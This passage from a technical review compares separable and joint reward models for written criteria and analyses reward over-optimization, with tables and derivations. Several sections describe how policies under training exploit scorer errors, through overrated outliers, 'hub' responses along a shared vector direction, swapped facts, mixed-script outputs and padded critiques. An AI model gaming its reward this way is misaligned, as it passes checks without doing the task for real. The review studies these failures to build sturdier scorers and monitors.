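But both checks define the planted preferences in terms of the frozen model's own vectors, so they confirm that the fitting procedure works but not that those vectors record what real people disagree about. Training a model to predict average preferences does little to preserve that information. Barreto and colleagues' results are consistent with this. When they trained a reward model without distinguishing users, refitting its last layer to each user did not improve its performance. Features trained on choices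 labelled by user did much better. Ten choices may also have been too few to refit a full layer.

### What the small number of dimensions shows

The number of useful dimensions varies with how the users were made.

| Model | Users | Dimensions after which gains were small |
|---|---|---|
| Reward features | Simulated, 13 likes and dislikes | 32 |
| Reward factorization | Language model playing PRISM participants | 6 |
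| Reward Basis Decomposition | Simulated, 10 concepts | 4 |
| Reward Basis Decomposition | Real, Community Alignment | 1 |

Shenfeld and colleagues found that the singular values of their table of choices also levelled off at roughly six dimensions. But they had only 40 choices per user, and more weights would be harder to estimate from so few. The figure of six therefore reflects the amount of data as well as the variety of preferences.

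These results are weak evidence of how many dimensions written criteria need. A user's choice is an overall judgment that combines accuracy, tone, length and many other qualities, and most people's overall judgments have a lot in common. Rubric writers use separate criteria to distinguish those qualities. A table with one row per user can therefore have a much lower rank than a table with one row per criterion, even for the same responses.

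### Reading a user's choices as text

P-GenRM is a joint alternative that takes a user's past choices in its prompt. It generates a description of the user and a list of weighted criteria, then scores the responses against them. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained it on example evaluations and then by reinforcement learning, with rewards for choosing the right response and for covering the user's stated preferences. The table gives accuracy in percent for scorers built on Llama 3.1 8B.

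| Scorer | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned reward model, same scores for everyone | 67.2 | 63.3 |
| PAL (user and response vectors) | 57.3 | 56.7 |
| Untrained judge, given past choices | 58.5 | 56.2 |
| P-GenRM | 72.7 | 65.3 |
| P-GenRM, average of many evaluations | 75.9 | 68.1 |

The comparison leaves out reward features, LoRe and the other two factorized models. The most similar model it includes is PAL, one version of which scores a response by the squared distance between the response's vector a and the user's vector b. Since ‖a − b‖² = ‖a‖² + ‖b‖² − 2⟨a, b⟩, adding two entries to each vector lets a dot product give the same score. PAL does worse than the reward model with no personal information. A separable scorer with that model's response encoder could match it by giving every user the same vector, so PAL's low accuracy must come from its encoder or its training.

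P-GenRM beats the non-personal model by 5.5 points on Chatbot Arena and 2.1 on PRISM. Some of this gain may come from reasoning before scoring, but P-GenRM's accuracy also depends on the user's own history. When it used only the preferences of eight similar users, accuracy fell to 66.9 percent on Chatbot Arena and 57.7 percent on PRISM.

This seems to conflict with Eldagla and colleagues' finding that personal weights add nothing on PRISM. One possible reason is that Zhang and colleagues used a version of PRISM filtered for users whose choices looked personal. Another is that past choices in text form preserve details that the frozen vectors lose. A third is that P-GenRM's training always paired a question with the same user's history, so a mismatched history may have hurt its performance. Running both methods on the same users and splits would help separate these explanations.

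The joint model needs far more computation when there are many users. To score one response for 1,000 users, a separable model needs one pass through the network and 1,000 short dot products. P-GenRM has to generate 1,000 evaluations, or 24,000 in its most accurate setting.

### Why a new criterion is harder than a new user

A separable model of users fits a new user's vector to that user's choices, so it does not need a criterion encoder. In Wikum and colleagues' retrieval experiments, fitted query vectors worked far better than vectors computed from the query's text. But a newly written criterion has no verdicts to fit, so the model must compute its vector from its text.

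A new user's tastes are likely to resemble those of earlier users, whereas a new criterion may concern something no earlier criterion mentioned. If the response encoder learned to represent tone, length and detail, it can accommodate a new user who likes short, formal answers. But the response vector may lack the information needed to judge the criterion "gives the dose for children under two".

Written criteria have the advantage of stating directly what a user's choices reveal only indirectly, but they can be less useful than a few choices. PRISM participants wrote instructions for how they wanted a language model to respond. In Shenfeld and colleagues' tests, responses that followed these instructions beat ordinary responses 61.9 percent of the time, while responses selected with weights fitted to five choices won 76.7 percent of the time. A language model judged the comparisons, which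 may have favoured the weights because they had also been trained on language-model judgments.

Barreto and colleagues' theory suggests how to collect training data for a criterion encoder. Suppose that m users each judge n pairs. For a fixed model and large m, the difference between its average loss on this data and its expected loss on new users is, with probability 1 − δ, at most about

√(2 ln(2/δ) · (A/n + B)/m)

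where A is the average variance of the loss within a user and B is the variance of the average loss between users. More judgments per user reduce only the first term. The same reasoning should apply if criteria replace users. With 10,000 verdicts and A five times B, the bound for 250 criteria with 40 verdicts each is about 2.2 times the bound for 2,500 criteria with four verdicts each. A developer should therefore favour many different criteria over many verdicts on each, at least until the verdicts per criterion become too few to check for errors.

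### One output for each quality

Multi-head models fix their criteria in advance, so they don't have to handle new ones. In the 8-billion-parameter version of Multi-Head ProbeRM, the five heads share an encoding with 49,152 entries, taken from six layers of the network. Wang and colleagues trained the heads on scores that two larger models gave to 18,800 responses.

This version averaged 68.1 percent accuracy across four benchmarks of overall preference, compared with 60.0 percent for ArmoRM. AutoRubric, a joint judge with a fixed written rubric and a base model of the same size, reached 55.8 percent and took about 20 times as long.

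This is not a fair test of separate against joint scoring, because the heads learned from larger models' scores and AutoRubric did not. In Wang and colleagues' own comparisons, averaged over two model sizes, an ordinary reward model with the same adapted network scored 61.9 percent. A single linear head trained on the average of the larger models' five scores reached 66.4, and five heads reached 67.0. Most of the improvement therefore came from the additional training signal and the richer encoding, and only 0.6 points came from having five heads.

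On one benchmark of 1,000 pairs, the evaluation also counted ties, refusals and unreadable answers as errors, which penalized some written judgments for their format. A 4-billion-parameter judge scored 16.1 percent on this benchmark, where random choices would score 50 percent.

To test whether the heads measure different things, Wang and colleagues had a language model damage one quality at a time in 200 good responses, and people corrected the edits. On average, the matching head's score always fell the most. But damaging clarity lowered the clarity score by 0.93 and the compliance score by 0.86, so those two heads overlap heavily. Damaging accuracy lowered the accuracy score by only 0.15 on a scale from 1 to 5. The score fell for 88 percent of responses, but other differences between responses could easily hide a drop that small. The edits may also have differed in severity.

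### Qualities as directions in a vector

Eldagla and colleagues looked for single qualities in the internal vector of a frozen reward model. Claude wrote pairs of responses that differed in one quality, such as formatting or safety. The researchers subtracted the average vector of the low examples from that of the high examples to get a direction for the quality. The dot product of a response's vector with this direction gives its score.

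Many of these directions nearly coincided. The effective rank of a set of directions, a measure based on their singular values, equals k for k perpendicular unit vectors. It was 3.5 for eleven qualities and 1.5 for the five most closely related. The directions for safety and values had a cosine similarity of 0.98, so by the distance inequality, the scores of a unit-length response vector on these two qualities can differ by at most 0.2.

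The procedure can produce a vector for a new criterion without human verdicts, because a language model can write responses that meet or fail the criterion. But the vector depends on which model writes them. When two models wrote examples for the same six qualities from identical prompts, their directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.67, compared with about 0.95 for directions from two halves of one model's examples. For repetition, the similarity between the two models' directions was −0.25, so a criterion against repetition could get a vector that rewards repetition. A developer could average directions from several models and check the resulting scores against human verdicts.

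Two criterion vectors can give similar scores even when their cosine similarity is low. Eldagla and colleagues fitted the shared preference direction separately to two halves of their users. The two directions had a cosine similarity of only 0.37, but their scores on held-out pairs correlated at 0.92. Response vectors probably vary much more in some directions than in others, so differences between criterion vectors along the directions with little variation have little effect on the scores.

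### Written criteria and late interaction

A brief search of preprints found no text reward model that embeds a written criterion separately from the response and reports its accuracy on verdicts about new criteria. It also found no late-interaction reward model for written criteria. The search was too narrow to show that none exist. CLM-8B and RubriX come closest, but neither embeds a written criterion separately from the response.

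Some rewards do use token-by-token matching, with a reference answer in place of the criterion. *Reward-Decomposed Reinforcement Learning for Immersive Video Role-Playing* (2026) uses BERTScore, which applies late interaction to the response and the reference. Let vᵢ be the response's token vectors and uⱼ the reference's n token vectors, all scaled to length one. The recall is

R = (1/n) Σⱼ maxᵢ ⟨uⱼ, vᵢ⟩

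which is the late-interaction score divided by the number of reference tokens. The precision P does the same in the other direction, by finding the best match in the reference for each response token. The reward is 2PR/(P + R). Precision falls when a response adds material unlike anything in the reference, so this reward can penalize additions, unlike ordinary late interaction with a causal encoder.

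An earlier proposal, *BERT as a Teacher* (2020), allows several references. Each part of the response gets credit for its best match in any of them, so a response could score well by combining parts of references that contradict each other.

A reference answer is one example of a good response, while a criterion describes a property that many different responses can share. A response may meet the criterion "states the dose in milligrams" even if its layout and wording differ from the reference. If the reference is "take 500 mg", the response "take 50 mg" will match it closely despite the different dose. The accuracy of reference matching is therefore poor evidence of how well late interaction would judge written criteria.

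### Joint judges and the missing comparison

The best available labels for comparing the two forms of scoring come from work on joint judges. Xie and colleagues built two datasets in which GPT-4o judged every response on every criterion in the question's rubric. PointRubric has 1,042 questions, each with six criteria and four responses. RaR-Science-Static has 1,500 science questions, with two responses and an average of 7.5 criteria per question.

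The three joint methods tested were written verdicts, a linear classifier on the model's internal state, and a comparison of the probabilities of "yes" and "no". The table gives weighted accuracy for PointRubric and macro-F1 for RaR-Science-Static.

| Dataset and model size | Written answer | Yes/no probability | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointRubric, 0.6B | 0.370 | 0.582 | 0.802 |
| PointRubric, 1.7B | 0.518 | 0.766 | 0.875 |
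| PointRubric, 8B | 0.888 | 0.907 | 0.914 |
| RaR-Science-Static, 0.6B | 0.413 | 0.433 | 0.793 |
| RaR-Science-Static, 1.7B | 0.443 | 0.449 | 0.835 |
| RaR-Science-Static, 8B | 0.609 | 0.756 | 0.864 |

The classifier on the smallest model beats written answers from the 8-billion-parameter model on the science questions. This makes the classifier a fairer baseline for a separable scorer than written verdicts. Beating written verdicts would not show that separation is harmless, because a joint model of the same size may do far better with a different output method.

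Differences near the top of the PointRubric scale mean little. In an audit of 600 verdicts, people agreed with GPT-4o 90.9 percent of the time, weighted by criterion, so the largest classifier's score of 0.914 may partly reflect GPT-4o's tendencies.

The brief search found no study that compares a separable scorer with joint judges on the same criterion labels, but PointRubric would make the comparison straightforward. A researcher could run a frozen 1.7-billion-parameter model once on each prompt-response pair and once on each criterion. Two trained linear maps would turn the model's internal states into d-dimensional vectors, whose dot product would be the score. The training questions provide 2,502 criteria and 10,008 verdicts, and the test questions have their own criteria. The result to compare with is 0.875. Repeating the test for several values of d would show whether longer vectors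 help.

Xie and colleagues deliberately made one of the four responses to each question meet every criterion and another meet few. A scorer that recognizes only general quality could get most of the verdicts on those two responses right. A researcher running the test should therefore report accuracy separately for the other two, and include two baselines, one that reads only the response and one that reads only the criterion. If the separable scorer failed, the researcher could not tell from PointRubric alone whether the response vectors or the criterion encoder was responsible, because four responses per criterion are too few to fit a criterion vector and test it on held-out responses.

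Testing against human labels would ensure that neither scorer could score well by reproducing GPT-4o's mistakes. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) provides 2,458 human yes/no verdicts, each on one criterion, for research answers and coding tasks. The research answers average 7,100 tokens, and a separable scorer would have to compress each one into a single vector before using the criterion.

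## What optimization does to a scorer's errors

A scorer's test accuracy is an average over ordinary responses. Best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning favour the responses with the highest scores, including those the scorer overrates. Suppose 2 percent of responses meet a criterion, and a scorer approves all of these along with 5 percent of the others. It is right about 95 percent of responses, but 71 percent of the responses it approves fail the criterion.

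In this example, selection still raises the share of responses that meet the criterion from 2 to 29 percent. Whether stronger selection keeps helping depends on the kind of errors the scorer makes.

### What best-of-n gains from an imperfect scorer

Let U be the proxy score and V the true score, each scaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 over the policy's responses. If the two are jointly normal with correlation ρ, then

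V = ρU + √(1 − ρ²) · W

where W is a standard normal variable independent of U. Best-of-n chooses the response with the highest U and ignores W, so W still averages zero among the chosen responses. The expected true score is therefore ρ times the expected maximum of n standard normal values.

| n | KL divergence | Expected maximum | True gain, ρ = 0.9 | True gain, ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6 | 1.03 | 0.93 | 0.51 |
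| 16 | 1.8 | 1.77 | 1.59 | 0.88 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 2.51 | 2.26 | 1.25 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 3.24 | 2.92 | 1.62 |

KL divergence is the usual measure of how far optimization has moved a policy from its starting point. For best-of-n, the standard formula is ln n − (n − 1)/n.

A missing interaction fits this model if the true score is the sum of a part that the scorer measures and an uncorrelated interaction that it misses. If the interaction accounts for a share s of the true score's variance, the correlation ρ between the proxy and true scores is √(1 − s). Missing 19 percent of the variance gives a correlation of 0.9, and missing 75 percent gives 0.5. With ρ = 0.5, choosing the sample with the highest proxy score out of a thousand raises the proxy score by 3.24 standard deviations on average and the true score by only 1.62. The gap widens with more samples, but the true score keeps rising.

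A similar argument works without normal distributions. Let m(u) be the average true score of responses whose proxy score is u. Since best-of-n selects only on the proxy score, the winner's expected true score is the average of m(u) over the winning proxy scores. Larger n makes the winning proxy scores higher, so the expected true score can fall as n grows only if m(u) decreases somewhere. In the normal case, m(u) is the straight line ρu.

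### Over-optimization in experiments

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found that the true score does fall in practice. Human labels would have been too expensive, so they defined the true score as the output of a 6-billion-parameter reward model. They labelled 100,000 pairs of responses with this model, trained smaller reward models (3 million to 3 billion parameters) on the labels, and optimized a policy against the smaller models.

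With d as the square root of the KL divergence, two formulas fit the true score:

best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β ln d)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and then falls. In the jointly normal case, the curve would be nearly a straight line with a slope of about 1.3ρ, so β measures the departure from that case. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results for n up to 60,000.

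Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the true score fell more slowly. More training data also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A larger policy started from a higher true score but peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Penalizing KL divergence during reinforcement learning had about the same effect as stopping earlier.

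*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that over-optimization also occurs in methods that train a policy on preferences without a separate reward model. The reinforcement-learning formula also fitted these methods' win rates, with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL divergence.

The most recent follow-up asks how much optimization a given amount of data can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that with M comparisons and a KL divergence of K, the true gain is at most

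σ√(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the standard deviation of the true score and p is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The bound holds for any scorer, separable or joint. However, the proof treats the quality of each response as independent of every other, so a comparison reveals nothing about responses outside it. Real reward models do generalize from one response to another.

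The experiments are still consistent with the formula. Aouad and colleagues trained reward models with up to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter model, and sampled up to 8,192 responses per prompt. The highest true gain grew roughly as √(ln M). For the smallest reward model, ln M fitted almost as well, so the exact form is uncertain. Either way, returns from additional data diminish quickly.

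All these reward models read the prompt and response together and have one fixed criterion, overall preference. Policies also exploit joint judges with written criteria. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) reports a run with a fixed rubric in which the reward rose almost to its maximum while the win rate against the original model showed no consistent improvement.

### What makes the true score fall

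Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to responses that are unlike the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers are always better in the training data, the reward model learns to reward length. It still rewards length in answers much longer than any in that data, where extra length no longer helps. The average true score m(u) then rises over ordinary lengths and falls beyond them. Best-of-n is limited to responses the policy already produces about once in n samples, whereas reinforcement learning can make rare responses common and then move further from the training data.

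Heavy-tailed errors also cause a decline. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the error is independent of the true score and has a sufficiently heavier tail than it, selecting for ever higher proxy scores brings the average true score back to its value before selection. The highest proxy scores then come almost entirely from large errors.

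For instance, let the true score be standard normal and let the error follow a heavy-tailed Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom. Responses with a proxy score of 3 have an average true score of 1.0. The average falls to 0.7 at a proxy score of 6 and 0.4 at 10. About one error in a thousand exceeds 10, so best-of-1,000 sampling can easily reach proxy scores this high.

Limiting the KL divergence does not prevent this. A policy can raise the average proxy score by about c by producing responses with proxy scores above t with probability c/t. If the tail is heavy, such responses are not very rare under the reference policy, so the KL divergence approaches zero as t grows. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the errors are instead light-tailed and independent, and the true score has no upper limit, relaxing the KL penalty raises the true score without limit.

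Tests of two open reward models found no clear evidence of heavy tails. On responses from a chat model, the scores looked approximately normal. A search for token sequences with extreme scores found none that would raise the average reward much at a low KL divergence. A separable scorer with unit-length vectors has a further safeguard, since its scores always lie between −1 and 1. But if ordinary scores have a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.05, a score of 0.9 is ten standard deviations above the mean. A bounded scorer can therefore behave much like a heavy-tailed one over the range that matters.

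If heavy tails don't explain the decline that Gao and colleagues measured, errors that depend on the true score may. Kwa and colleagues suggest this and give an example in which errors average zero at every level of true quality. The true score is standard normal, and the error has a standard deviation of 2 when the true score is between −1 and 1 and is zero otherwise. In other words, the scorer judges very good and very bad responses perfectly but is unreliable on middling ones. The average true score is 0.87 at a proxy score of 2, 0.45 at 3 and 0.29 at 4, because most of the highest scores belong to overrated middling responses. (Kwa and colleagues give the eventual limit as 0. It is actually 1, but the average gets close to 1 only at proxy scores that no sample would reach.)

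The true score can also fall without random error, if meeting one criterion uses up something that another needs. Suppose an answer of fixed length spends a share a of its words on dosage and the rest on warnings, with diminishing returns on each, so its true score is √a + √(1 − a). The proxy score measures only the dosage part, √a. As a rises from 0.2 to 0.5, the proxy score rises from 0.45 to 0.71 and the true score from 1.34 to 1.41. At a = 0.9, the proxy score reaches 0.95, but the true score falls to 1.26. An answer with no warnings gets the highest possible proxy score and a true score of 1.

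### Errors among the best responses

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, calculate how much errors at each level of the proxy score matter. Under the usual training objective, which is the average reward minus β times the KL divergence, the best possible policy multiplies the original probability of each response by exp(reward/β) and rescales. (This β is a setting of the training run, unrelated to the constant in Gao and colleagues' formulas.) If the original proxy scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the true score after optimization is

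∫₀¹ m(u) e^(u/β) du / (β(e^(1/β) − 1))

The KL divergence depends only on β, so errors in the scorer affect the result only through m(u). With β = 0.1, the exponential gives 63 percent of the weight to the top tenth of proxy scores and less than 1 percent to the bottom half. The KL divergence at that setting is 1.3, less than that of best-of-16.

Zhang and colleagues use the formula to compare scorers that are perfect except that they reverse the order of some responses. If the scorer reverses the top half, the win rate against the original policy peaks at about 63 percent and falls to 50 as optimization gets stronger. If it reverses only the top tenth, the win rate peaks at about 92.5 percent and falls to 90. Reversing the worst responses has almost no effect at strong optimization.

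Their version of the theorem assumes that the proxy score determines the true score exactly, which rules out a scorer that gives good and bad responses the same score. The formula doesn't need that assumption when m(u) is an average. If a scorer cannot distinguish good responses from near misses at the top of its range, m(u) levels off there, and so does the true score.

Zhang and colleagues tried to improve rubrics where it matters most by having GPT-4.1 compare pairs of strong responses and add criteria that distinguished them. A smaller model then judged each criterion jointly with the response and supplied the reward for training an 8-billion-parameter policy. On health questions, the policy's win rate against a stronger reference model was 21.7 percent with rubrics written from the prompt alone, 22.4 percent after comparing one pair of good responses, 26.5 percent after one pair of excellent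 responses, and 34.4 percent after four pairs of excellent and varied responses. They report that the better rubrics also reduced over-optimization in longer runs. They intentionally used GPT-4.1 both to write the rubrics and to judge the results, which leaves open how much of the improvement human raters would have noticed.

Criteria that distinguish excellent responses from good ones are likely to be specific. "Mentions the dose" may separate weak answers from adequate ones, while "adjusts the dose for the kidney disease mentioned in the question" separates adequate answers from excellent ones. A separable scorer may handle the general criterion well and the specific one badly, and strong optimization makes accuracy on the specific one more important.

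### Responses with nearly equal vectors

If two responses have nearly equal vectors, a separable scorer gives them nearly the same score on every criterion. By the distance inequality with the roles of criterion and response exchanged, their scores on a criterion vector of length one differ by at most the distance between the response vectors. Rewording the criterion or adding more criteria doesn't remove this limit. A joint scorer that rates the two responses equally on one criterion can still tell them apart on another.

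The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) describes the general problem as compression, in which an evaluator that reduces many qualities to a few numbers must give some different behaviours the same reward. In their example, a valid proof and a fabricated argument receive identical scores.

The formula for the best possible policy shows what training does with such a pair. If π₀ is the original policy, π the trained one and r the reward,

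π(A)/π(B) = π₀(A)/π₀(B) · exp((r_A − r_B)/β)

If responses A and B receive exactly equal rewards, the ratio of their probabilities never changes, however strong the optimization. Suppose A states correctly who owes a debt, B swaps the debtor and creditor, and the original policy produces them equally often. Training makes both more common and responses that do not mention the debt less common, but A's share of the pair remains 50 percent. Scoring A and B equally reduces the possible gain from training but does not cause a decline.

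In practice, the rewards will differ slightly because of wording or length. The table gives A's share of the pair for three small differences.

| β | Equal scores | A higher by 0.01 | B higher by 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50% | 52% | 48% |
| 0.01 | 50% | 73% | 27% |
| 0.002 | 50% | 99% | 1% |

Strong optimization makes the policy almost certain to choose the higher-scoring response, even when the difference in score is negligible. If the difference favours A, the scorer works as intended even though its vectors are almost equal. If it favours B, the policy learns to get the debt backwards. A penalty on the correct response has the same effect. For example, if the correct response needs 40 more words and the reward includes a length penalty of 0.00025 per word, B gains the same advantage of 0.01.

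The training algorithm can amplify small differences further. GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, samples a group of responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. A group whose rewards lie within 0.01 of each other therefore produces as strong a training signal as one whose rewards range from 0 to 1. Random differences cancel out over many groups, but a consistent bias towards B does not. Motwani and colleagues use a variant that subtracts the average but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so it doesn't amplify small differences.

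### A direction that all criteria share

Criterion vectors often point in similar directions, partly because criteria are all short statements about responses. Let μ be the average of k criterion vectors g₁, …, g_k. Adding tμ to a response vector changes the score on criterion i by t⟨μ, gᵢ⟩. The average change is t‖μ‖², which is positive when t > 0 and μ is nonzero. If every gᵢ also has a positive dot product with μ, the score rises on every criterion, even those that contradict each other.

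For criterion vectors of length one with an average pairwise cosine similarity of c,

‖μ‖² = (1 + (k − 1)c)/k

A unit-length response vector pointing along μ has an average score of ‖μ‖, the highest possible. With 12 criteria and an average similarity of 0.5 between them, this maximum is 0.74.

A small example shows how this can reward a response that meets no criterion. Let three criteria share their first entry and each have one entry of their own:

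- g₁ = (0.8, 0.6, 0, 0)
- g₂ = (0.8, 0, 0.6, 0)
- g₃ = (0.8, 0, 0, 0.6)

The first entry of a response vector might represent a confident medical tone, and the others whether the response meets each criterion.

| Response | Vector | Score on 1 | Score on 2 | Score on 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meets criterion 1 only | (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0) | 0.96 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.64 |
| Meets all three | (0.6, 0.46, 0.46, 0.46) | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
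| Meets none, all tone | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

A threshold of 0.6 correctly classifies the first two responses. If the original policy almost never writes responses like the third, the scorer looks accurate in testing. But the third response has the highest average, so training on this reward favors responses like it. Applying a threshold to each criterion does not help, because the third response passes any threshold that the second passes.

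One remedy is to subtract a shared component from the criterion vectors. The developer should use the mean vector of a large, varied set of criteria, because subtracting the mean of the rubric's own three vectors makes them add up to zero, which gives every response an average score of exactly zero. In this example, the mean of the larger set would be close to (0.8, 0, 0, 0), and subtracting it gives the three responses averages of 0.16, 0.28 and 0, which puts them in the right order.

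Good responses tend to meet most criteria, so part of the shared direction μ may represent general quality, and removing μ would discard that part too. The shared direction becomes a problem when a policy can move its responses along μ without improving them. Criteria with negative weights reduce this problem, because a shift along μ also raises their scores, which lowers the reward.

Retrieval researchers call a related effect hubness, in which a few documents are among the closest matches for many unrelated queries. A response whose vector lies near μ is a hub for criteria. Suppose each of 16 responses has a criterion-specific score with a standard deviation of 0.04, and one response also scores an extra 0.10 on every criterion because of its position along μ. That response will rank first on about three-quarters of the criteria, compared with one in 16 by chance. A policy under training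 can learn to produce hubs, which arise by accident in search engines.

A developer can monitor for this with little extra work by scoring responses on unrelated control criteria, such as "Gives a recipe for bread" for a medical answer. If the control scores rise along with the rubric scores during training, the policy is probably moving along the shared direction. Motwani and colleagues reduced over-optimization by adding a new criterion every 100 training steps and comparing responses in pairs. Their policy was still improving after 1,000 steps. New criteria would help less with a separable scorer if their vectors had the same shared direction as the old ones.

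### Training on embedding similarity

Several projects have used dot products of separately encoded inputs as rewards. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025) describes how an agent in robotics or games can receive, as its reward, the cosine similarity between a text goal and an image of its current situation. The goal serves as the criterion, although it describes a scene rather than a text.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter language model on Tibetan translation and headline writing. A frozen encoder turned each output and a reference text into vectors, and the reward depended on their cosine similarity. To focus training on real improvements, they set the reward to zero below a minimum similarity and rescaled it above that point. They used GRPO with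 eight outputs per prompt.

The reward worked well in their tests. Training with it preserved more of the model's existing ability than ordinary fine-tuning on the same tasks, and the model scored 5.15 points higher on a Chinese reading test. Language-model judges also preferred the headlines it wrote. But reinforcement learning ran for only one pass through the data at a low learning rate, so the optimization pressure was modest.

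Zhang and colleagues had trained the encoder to give translations similar vectors, so an output that mixed Chinese and Tibetan could score as well as one written entirely in Tibetan. To guard against this form of reward hacking, they added a second reward from a simple rule that checks which script the output uses. A rule outside the scorer can make a distinction that the vectors lack, but only if someone notices that it is missing.

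The experiment compares an output with a reference text, so it does not test whether a separable scorer can judge outputs against written criteria when a policy is optimized against it. A criterion also constrains the response less than a reference text does, which gives the policy more ways to raise its score.

Similarity rewards can also be hacked when the scorer compares texts jointly. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, trained models to write critiques, rewarding them for similarity to human critiques as judged by a language model that read both. On 49 labelled examples, the most accurate measure of similarity was recall, the share of the human points that the model's critique covered. In training, however, rewarding recall tended to produce excessive or repetitive critiques, since extra points can't lower recall. Wang and colleagues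 switched to a measure that also penalizes unmatched points. The sample is tiny, but the result shows how the most accurate measure on fixed examples can still be a poor reward.

### Rerankers with more candidates

Search engines test joint scorers at larger scale, because a reranker that reads more candidates has more chances to overrate one. Jacob, Lindgren and colleagues (2024) found in *Drowning in Documents* that the best available rerankers improved results at first as they scored more documents, but the benefit gradually declined, and beyond some point the results could get worse. The first version of the paper also reported that rerankers frequently gave high scores to documents with no words or meaning in common with the query. The abstract of the revised version omits this finding.

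Later results differ by reranker and by task.

- In *BRIGHT+* (2025), a small cross-encoder did worse with 100 candidates than with 10.
- In *Single-Turn LLM Reformulation Powered Multi-Stage Hybrid Re-Ranking for Tip-of-the-Tongue Known-Item Retrieval* (2026), the cross-encoder monoT5 did best with 50 candidates, and worse with 100 to 300.
- In *Revisiting Text Ranking in Deep Research* (2026), monoT5 improved an agent's recall by 6.2 percent when the number of candidates rose from 10 to 20, and by another 2.1 percent when it rose to 50.
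- In *Training Documents Reranker with Search Rubrics for Deep Research Agent* (2026), a reranker trained on rubrics stopped helping beyond 30 or 40 documents, possibly because it read them all in one long input.
- In *Compute Allocation for Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval Agents* (2026), the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash raised nDCG@10 from 33 with 10 candidates to 40 with 100.

Both monoT5 results show gains up to 50 candidates. Metinov and Arziev's shared-cache reranker got worse with more candidates until they trained it for 39 minutes on web search data. It then improved up to 100 candidates, where it reached an nDCG@10 of 0.682, compared with 0.637 for a cross-encoder on the same candidates. Joint scoring therefore does not necessarily get worse as candidates are added within that range.

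These findings carry over only partly to best-of-n. In search, the first stage puts the most promising documents at the top, so each additional candidate is less likely to be relevant. Once the candidates include all the relevant documents, adding more can only introduce errors. In best-of-n, the thousandth sample is as likely to be good as the first, so a larger n helps unless m(u) falls.

Discarding the first stage's score may explain part of the decline in search. *RidgeRank* (2026) combined a cross-encoder's score with the original retriever's on 24 sets of visual documents. The cross-encoder alone was never the best choice, and it scored 1.5 points lower on average than the best combination. The two scorers evidently made different errors. If two scorers each had a correlation of 0.8 with the true score and independent errors of equal size, averaging them would raise the correlation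 to 0.88 and the true gain from best-of-16 from 1.41 to 1.56. A policy would also have to find outputs that both scorers overrate. A separable scorer could therefore be useful alongside a joint judge, even if it is less accurate.

### Comparing the two forms under equal pressure

None of these experiments varies only the form of the scorer. Gao et al. and Aouad et al. varied the size of the reward model and the amount of data, but all their reward models had the same joint design. Gao et al. found weak evidence that reward models with equal held-out loss are about equally robust to optimization, whatever their size and training data. If this also held across designs, separable scoring would be no more exploitable than its accuracy implies. The two faults derived above are reasons to doubt that it does, because both concern responses that may be rare in held-out data.

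A researcher could test this directly by training a separable and a joint scorer from the same base model on the same verdicts, then using each to select the best of up to 1,000 responses to each prompt. The criteria should be new to both scorers. A stronger judge would provide the true scores, and people would check a sample of the selected responses. Since the joint scorer would probably be more accurate to begin with, the researcher should also train a weaker joint scorer that matches the separable one's accuracy on ordinary responses.

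Fitting Gao and colleagues' best-of-n formula to the results would distinguish between two explanations. If the separable scorer has a lower α than the equally accurate joint scorer but a similar β, it mainly misses gains that the joint scorer would capture. If its β is higher, the true score falls sooner, and the separable form makes the scorer easier to exploit. Best-of-n alone would probably understate the second effect because it doesn't train the policy on the scorer's errors. The test should therefore include a reinforcement-learning run.

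## Image rewards that have been optimized against

Developers of image generators have trained heavily against both separable and joint rewards. A text-to-image generator turns a prompt such as "a red book and a yellow vase" into an image, and a reward model scores how well the image fits the prompt, how good it looks, or both. The prompt is the criterion and the image is the response.

Separation is harder for image rewards than for text rewards, where the response encoder also receives the user's question. An image encoder receives only the picture, so its vector has to cover anything a prompt might mention. CLIP-type encoders represent counts, positions and which colour belongs to which object poorly. If separation limits image rewards, they should fail more often on these details than on overall style.

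### Which image rewards are separable

CLIPScore is the cosine similarity between CLIP's vectors for the image and the prompt. PickScore and HPSv2 have the same form but use versions of CLIP fine-tuned on people's choices between images.

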